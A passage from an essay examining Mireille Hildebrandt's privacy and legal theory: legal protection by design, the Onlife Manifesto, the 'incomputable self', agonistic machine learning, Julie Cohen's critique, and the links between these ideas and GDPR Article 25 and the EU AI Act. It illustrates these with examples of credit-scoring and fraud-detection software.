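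But Diver overstates the lack of concrete suggestions. In the COHUBICOL proposal, Hildebrandt mentions open-source software, so that outsiders can test a system before they contest its output, and default settings that correct for bias in the training data. She also suggests that legal prediction software could run different algorithms on the same data and show where their results differ. An engineer could add this to the fraud detector. If one model gave the man 84 per cent and another gave him 35, the agency would have reason to review his case before stopping his money, and his lawyer could cite the difference.

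Her other tools are meant for people judging a technology. COHUBICOL's online typology of legal technologies examines existing products and their makers' claims, so it is more useful to buyers than to designers. In a Dutch interview in September 2026, Hildebrandt also set out three questions to ask of any innovation. *Mireille Hildebrandt over recht, de rechtstaat, kunstmatige intelligentie en ethiek* (Baijens, 2026) reports them as follows: which problem it solves and for whom, which problem it leaves unsolved and whose problem that is, and which new problems it creates and for whom.

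For the fraud detector, the answers might be that it saves the agency work, does nothing for people who never claim the money they are entitled to, and leaves some honest claimants without an income while they prove their innocence. Those answers could lead an agency to drop the project, which no list of design features would do, but they do not specify what an engineer should build if the project goes ahead.

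LPbD gives engineers some things to build, including notices, records and a way for officials to overrule the software. It does not specify how long payments should continue during an appeal, how detailed an explanation has to be, or how many false accusations are too many. Hildebrandt does not leave these choices to engineers because she thinks that in a democracy they belong to the people and the courts. But legislators and judges need guidance too, and she has given them little more detail than she has given engineers.

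## The onlife world and the incomputable self in privacy theory and EU policy

Hildebrandt's work on the onlife world and on privacy explains what legal protection by design (LPbD) needs to protect, which is mainly a person's ability to challenge how a system has classified her. Some of this work began in workshops organised by the European Commission, so it is a natural place to look for her influence on EU policy.

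### From Commission workshops to the onlife world

Floridi's word "onlife" entered EU policy discussions through DG Connect, the European Commission's department for digital technology. DG Connect brought together a group of scholars, chaired by Floridi and including Hildebrandt, to ask whether policymakers needed new concepts for a hyperconnected world. The group worked through 2012 and released a short text in Brussels on 8 February 2013. The book that followed, *The Onlife Manifesto* (Floridi, 2015), opens with this history and adds commentaries and essays by the members.

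The group argued that policymakers still imagine people as separate, fully rational individuals. It proposed a "relational" self, which is free but shaped by its relations with other people and with technology. Ganascia, in *Commentary on the Onlife Manifesto*, agreed but said the idea was hardly new, since the factions of the French Revolution had fought over how to combine freedom with social ties.

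Hildebrandt's contribution to the manifesto is easiest to see in its passage on privacy, which calls for public life to allow "an empowering opacity of the self", deliberate forgetfulness and the chance to reinvent oneself. Her own chapter in the book asks for the same things in almost the same words. Floridi credits the manifesto to the whole group, so it is unclear from the book who first wrote the passage, but the match is good evidence that she helped to shape it.

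She also disagreed with parts of the text. One of its headings is "Game Over for Modernity?", and she warned that giving up on modernity might mean giving up limited government too. In her own commentary she objected to the group's habit of thinking in pairs, such as public and private. She argued that people who believe a set of categories covers everything stop looking for what it leaves out, as when the users of a risk analysis wrongly take it to be complete. She later made a similar argument about profiles of people.

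Floridi's word "onlife" refers to the disappearing boundary between online and offline, but Hildebrandt was more interested in surroundings that anticipate people. When a customer asks a bank manager for a loan, she guesses what he will make of her answers, and he guesses what she is trying to convey. Sociologists call this mutual guessing "double contingency". If software scores the customer instead, it draws on a mass of data about her behaviour, while she doesn't know what it infers about her. Hildebrandt calls this a single contingency and wants to restore the double one, partly through interfaces that show people how systems are profiling them.

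On this basis, Hildebrandt proposed a legal right "to co-determine how we will be read" in her 2015 book, which warned about how hidden predictions affect fundamental rights.

Hildebrandt's participation in the Onlife Initiative is well documented, but it does not show that she changed EU policy. The book carries a disclaimer that its views do not necessarily reflect the official opinion of the EU.

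### Why one person can have several profiles

In her 2019 article, Hildebrandt mentions the time of a purchase as a trivial detail that could sway a credit decision. Suppose a nurse who works nights applies for credit at an online shop at three in the morning, and the shop's software turns her down because it has learned that people who buy at night repay less often.

The article begins with how people come to be who they are. Hildebrandt takes a distinction between "I" and "me" from the American philosopher George Herbert Mead. If the nurse thinks of herself as careful with money, that description belongs to her "me", which she has built partly from how parents, colleagues and banks have treated her. The "I" is the one doing the thinking. Any description she gives of her "I" becomes part of her "me", and she can then accept or reject that description. Hildebrandt concludes that data can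 record only what an outsider might say about the nurse, not the position from which she responds.

Hildebrandt then turns to the choices that go into the software. She uses the computer scientist Tom Mitchell's definition of machine learning, in which a program learns if experience improves its performance at some task, according to some measure. People have to choose the task, the measure and the experience. The shop's engineers could ask the software to predict a missed payment within three months or a loss over five years. They could judge it by how many defaulters it catches or by how few reliable customers it turns away, and train it on purchases or on repayment records. Each combination might give the nurse a different score.

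Mitchell points out that a program without prior assumptions has no rational basis for classifying cases it has not seen before. Hildebrandt infers that some bias is unavoidable in machine learning, and even useful, so engineers need to ask whether a particular bias suits the purpose.

A model can also fit its data well and still be dangerous to act on. Hildebrandt describes software meant to help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to send to hospital. It treated asthma, chest pain and recent heart problems as signs of low risk, when doctors knew they were signs of high risk. Doctors had routinely sent such patients to hospital, where treatment probably improved their outcomes. The software had found a real pattern in the records, but a doctor who relied on it might have kept high-risk patients at home.

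Hildebrandt concludes that there are always several ways to compute the same person, some of them radically different. Problems arise when organisations treat one result as the truth. Hildebrandt adapts an old sociological maxim to make this point, writing that a situation which data-driven agents define as real is real in its consequences. For example, if shops, landlords and employers all act on a score that marks a nurse as unreliable, she will find it hard to get credit, a flat or a new job, whether or not the score is right.

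### Agonistic machine learning

Hildebrandt wants companies and governments that base decisions on machine learning to explore other ways of representing the same person or event as data, and to make these alternatives available. She calls this "agonistic machine learning", after political theorists such as Chantal Mouffe who think ongoing disagreement is healthy for democracy. The name also plays on "agnostic", her word for the mistaken belief that software has no bias.

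Hildebrandt relies on a proposal by Jake Hofman, Amit Sharma and Duncan Watts for how to conduct research that predicts social behaviour. They propose that researchers exploring data should disclose all their design choices and report more than one measure of performance, and that those who want to confirm a finding should publicly register their design before they start. Hildebrandt adds that the people affected should have a say in the choice of task, measure and data.

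In the nurse's case, the shop might have to disclose that it uses the time of purchase and show how the software performs without it. The nurse could ask a consumer organisation to act for her, as EU data protection law allows. The organisation might find that a model based on repayment records predicts defaults just as well and approves her application.

That would embarrass the shop, but it might not get her the credit. Hildebrandt accepts that a shop may lawfully refuse credit on trivial grounds, because it is free to choose its contracts unless discrimination law or another rule forbids it. Hildebrandt also leaves open who should decide when two reasonable models disagree. A rival model may also need more information about the nurse, such as her work schedule, so disputing one profile could expose her to more surveillance.

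### Whether accurate prediction refutes the argument

In computer science, a problem is incomputable if no single algorithm can always answer it correctly. Hildebrandt mentions this meaning, but her argument does not depend on it. She accepts that engineers can turn behaviour into data and make useful predictions, but even accurate predictions do not refute her main claim. If the shop correctly predicts that the nurse will miss a payment, it has not shown that its profile is the only valid one, or that she could not have acted differently had she known about it.

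It does weaken some of the supporting arguments. Hildebrandt says it is "simply wrong" to assume that an ideal mathematical function underlies human behaviour, as one might underlie a game of checkers. But a lender only needs a pattern that lasts long enough to make money. She also cites David Wolpert's "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no learning method is best for every possible problem, but a method can still work well on a lender's particular problem. She quotes doubts from 2017 about how close machine learning was to human learning. AI has become far more capable since then, so a theory of privacy should not depend on its weaknesses.

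Hildebrandt's better reply is that predictions can become accurate by changing people. If the nurse learns that shopping at night hurts her score, she may start to organise her life around the software. Hildebrandt fears that people who do this constantly will internalise the software's logic and lose some of their inner life. She quotes Hannah Arendt's remark that the trouble with behaviourism, which explains people by their observable behaviour, is not that it is wrong but that it could become true.

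If people are incomputable by nature, it is unclear why they need protection from computation. "Incomputable" seems to combine claims of fact with a norm. The same data can support different models, which an engineer can check by building two. The claim that data can never capture the "I" is philosophical, and no test of accuracy could settle it. The norm is that organisations should leave people room to respond and not hold them to a single profile.

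To get from the facts to the norm, Hildebrandt also has to assume that people's ability to act on their own judgement is worth protecting, even if some efficiency is lost. Without that assumption, a lender could agree that its model is one of many and still use it because it is the most profitable. Many people would accept this assumption, but they could do so without believing that the self is incomputable.

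### Cohen's use of the idea, and her objection

Joshi's *Privacy Theory 101* (2020) explained the article in a blog series on theories of privacy, which shows that people outside Hildebrandt's circle were reading it. Cohen, the Georgetown law professor who had reviewed the 2015 book, made more use of the article.

Cohen (2019), in *Turning Privacy Inside Out*, argues that lawyers are wrong to put the individual and her consent at the centre of privacy, because people cannot meaningfully consent to uses of their data that even the companies have not yet thought of. She wants lawyers to focus instead on the conditions that give people "breathing room" to develop, such as gaps that stop information from flowing freely between systems. Citing Hildebrandt, she writes that gaps and breakdowns help to "render selves incomputable". This makes Hildebrandt's idea easier to defend, because incomputability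 becomes something that a person's surroundings can support or destroy. Cohen also recommends agonistic machine learning to open up policy choices.

Cohen calls the right to "co-determine how we will be read" a promising start, but she worries that the wording will lead lawyers back to individual consent. She would rather hold organisations accountable to whole communities. Hildebrandt already goes some way towards this in her article by supporting collective complaints and public involvement in design, so Cohen's objection is mostly about emphasis.

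Cohen and Hildebrandt disagree more seriously about purpose limitation, though Cohen does not present it as a dispute with Hildebrandt. This EU rule requires an organisation to specify why it is collecting personal data and forbids it to use them for an incompatible purpose. Hildebrandt thinks the rule also improves machine learning, because engineers need a clear purpose to choose suitable data. Cohen thinks its defenders claim too much for it. If a grocery chain may use purchase records only for food marketing, somebody has to track every inference that software draws from them. That tracking requires more surveillance and, in her view, still would not work.

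They also disagree about how to remedy a bad profile. Hildebrandt wants rival profiles, while Cohen suggests that some decisions, such as who gets credit or disability benefits, might respect people more if they were less personalised. For example, a shop that offered every employed customer the same small credit limit would not need to know when the nurse goes shopping.

Cohen's article is good evidence that a leading privacy scholar found the incomputable self useful, but she had already worked with Hildebrandt. The two organised the 2018 conference in Tel Aviv where Hildebrandt presented her paper, and both articles appeared in the same issue of the journal.

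They agree that hiding people's identities is not enough. In her talk *Privacy as the Protection of the Incomputable Self*, Hildebrandt (2019) discussed differential privacy, which adds random noise so that published statistics reveal almost nothing about any one person. She said it makes people harder to identify, but they can still be manipulated. A shop could learn from perfectly anonymous statistics that night shoppers are a bad risk, and then refuse the nurse.

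### Article 25 and its origins

The clearest parallel in EU law to Hildebrandt's work is Article 25 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. The article, titled "Data protection by design and by default", requires organisations that control personal data to build the regulation's principles and safeguards into their systems and, by default, to process only the data they need for each purpose.

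This sounds much like LPbD, which Hildebrandt was already writing about before the Commission published its draft in 2012. But in *Data Protection by Design and Technology Neutral Law*, Hildebrandt and Tielemans (2013) were commenting on a duty already in the draft. They tested it against three aims: protecting rights that a particular technology threatens, leaving room for innovation, and keeping the law from going out of date. Hildebrandt wrote in her Onlife chapter that the draft could be a "game changer", because companies would face fines of up to 2 per cent of global turnover and would have to prove that they had complied.

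In *Data Protection by Design and by Default*, the Norwegian legal scholar Lee Bygrave (2017) traces Article 25 to other origins, namely "privacy by design", which the Canadian privacy commissioner Ann Cavoukian had promoted, and older work on privacy-enhancing technologies. The EU's 1995 data protection directive had already called for protective measures at the design stage, though mainly for security. A German law required engineers to design systems that use as little personal data as possible.

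Bygrave also discusses *I v Finland*, a 2008 judgment of the European Court of Human Rights. A woman with HIV suspected that people had read her records at a public hospital without permission, but the hospital had not kept a full log of who opened them. Finnish law allowed her to claim compensation for unlawful disclosure. The court held that this was not enough and that she was entitled to "practical and effective protection" against unauthorised access in the first place.

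Bygrave does not mention Hildebrandt, and Hildebrandt connects legal protection by design (LPbD) to Cavoukian's work. Article 25 resembles Hildebrandt's proposal, probably because both draw on privacy by design. She is documented as analysing the draft and arguing for it in public, but nothing in this history suggests that the drafters took the duty from her.

The resemblance is also only partial. Bygrave describes the default rule as keeping data "lean and locked up", but a shop could store very little about the nurse, guard it well and still refuse her without giving her a useful reason. Article 25 comes closer to LPbD where it requires systems to protect people's other GDPR rights, including rights to information about automated decisions.

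Bygrave was much less hopeful than Hildebrandt about what the duty would achieve. He found its language too vague for engineers and its incentives weak. The duty binds the organisations that control the data, although other companies often make the basic design decisions.

### The AI Act and the search for violations

The evidence for a link with the EU's AI Act is thinner. In November 2021, seven months after the Commission proposed the Act, Hildebrandt lectured to law students in Nijmegen. *Privacy as the Right to an Incomputable Self* (Hildebrandt, 2021), her slides for the lecture, pairs the Act with LPbD and with fundamental rights impact assessments, in which an organisation examines how a system could affect people's rights. The EU adopted the Act in 2024. Its duties take effect in stages and include such assessments for certain high-risk systems. The lecture shows that she connected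 these ideas with the Act early on, but not that she advised the legislators, so this link is a resemblance too.

Hildebrandt has also argued that such assessments should look for violations of rights, which need no proof of harm. According to COHUBICOL's *Hildebrandt stresses the need to steer free from harm-approach*, she said this in a reply to a keynote by the legal scholar Nadya Purtova at a conference in Utrecht. Someone who sues for negligence has to show damage, but she pointed out that the EU's Court of Justice does not require this to find that a fundamental right has been violated. She added that the GDPR requires organisations to consider everyone whom their use of data may affect, including people whose data they do not hold.

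*I v Finland*, a case from a different court, shows why this matters. The patient could not prove that anyone had read her file, because the hospital had kept no proper log. An assessor who looked only for proven harm might have found nothing wrong, but the court found a violation. The same reasoning would help people who cannot tell how a hidden score has harmed them.

Looking for violations determines what counts as a problem, but assessors would still need some idea of how badly people might suffer to decide which problems to fix first. Article 25 also requires organisations to consider the likelihood and severity of risks to people's rights.

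Hildebrandt also contrasted European and Anglo-American legal theory. She said European theory takes violations seriously in their own right, and she called Anglo-American theory "marinated" in utilitarianism, the view that what matters is the balance of benefits and harms. This contrast is too neat, since her own 2019 article ends with the "equal respect and concern" that governments owe to each person. She takes that principle from Ronald Dworkin, an American philosopher who was one of utilitarianism's best-known critics.
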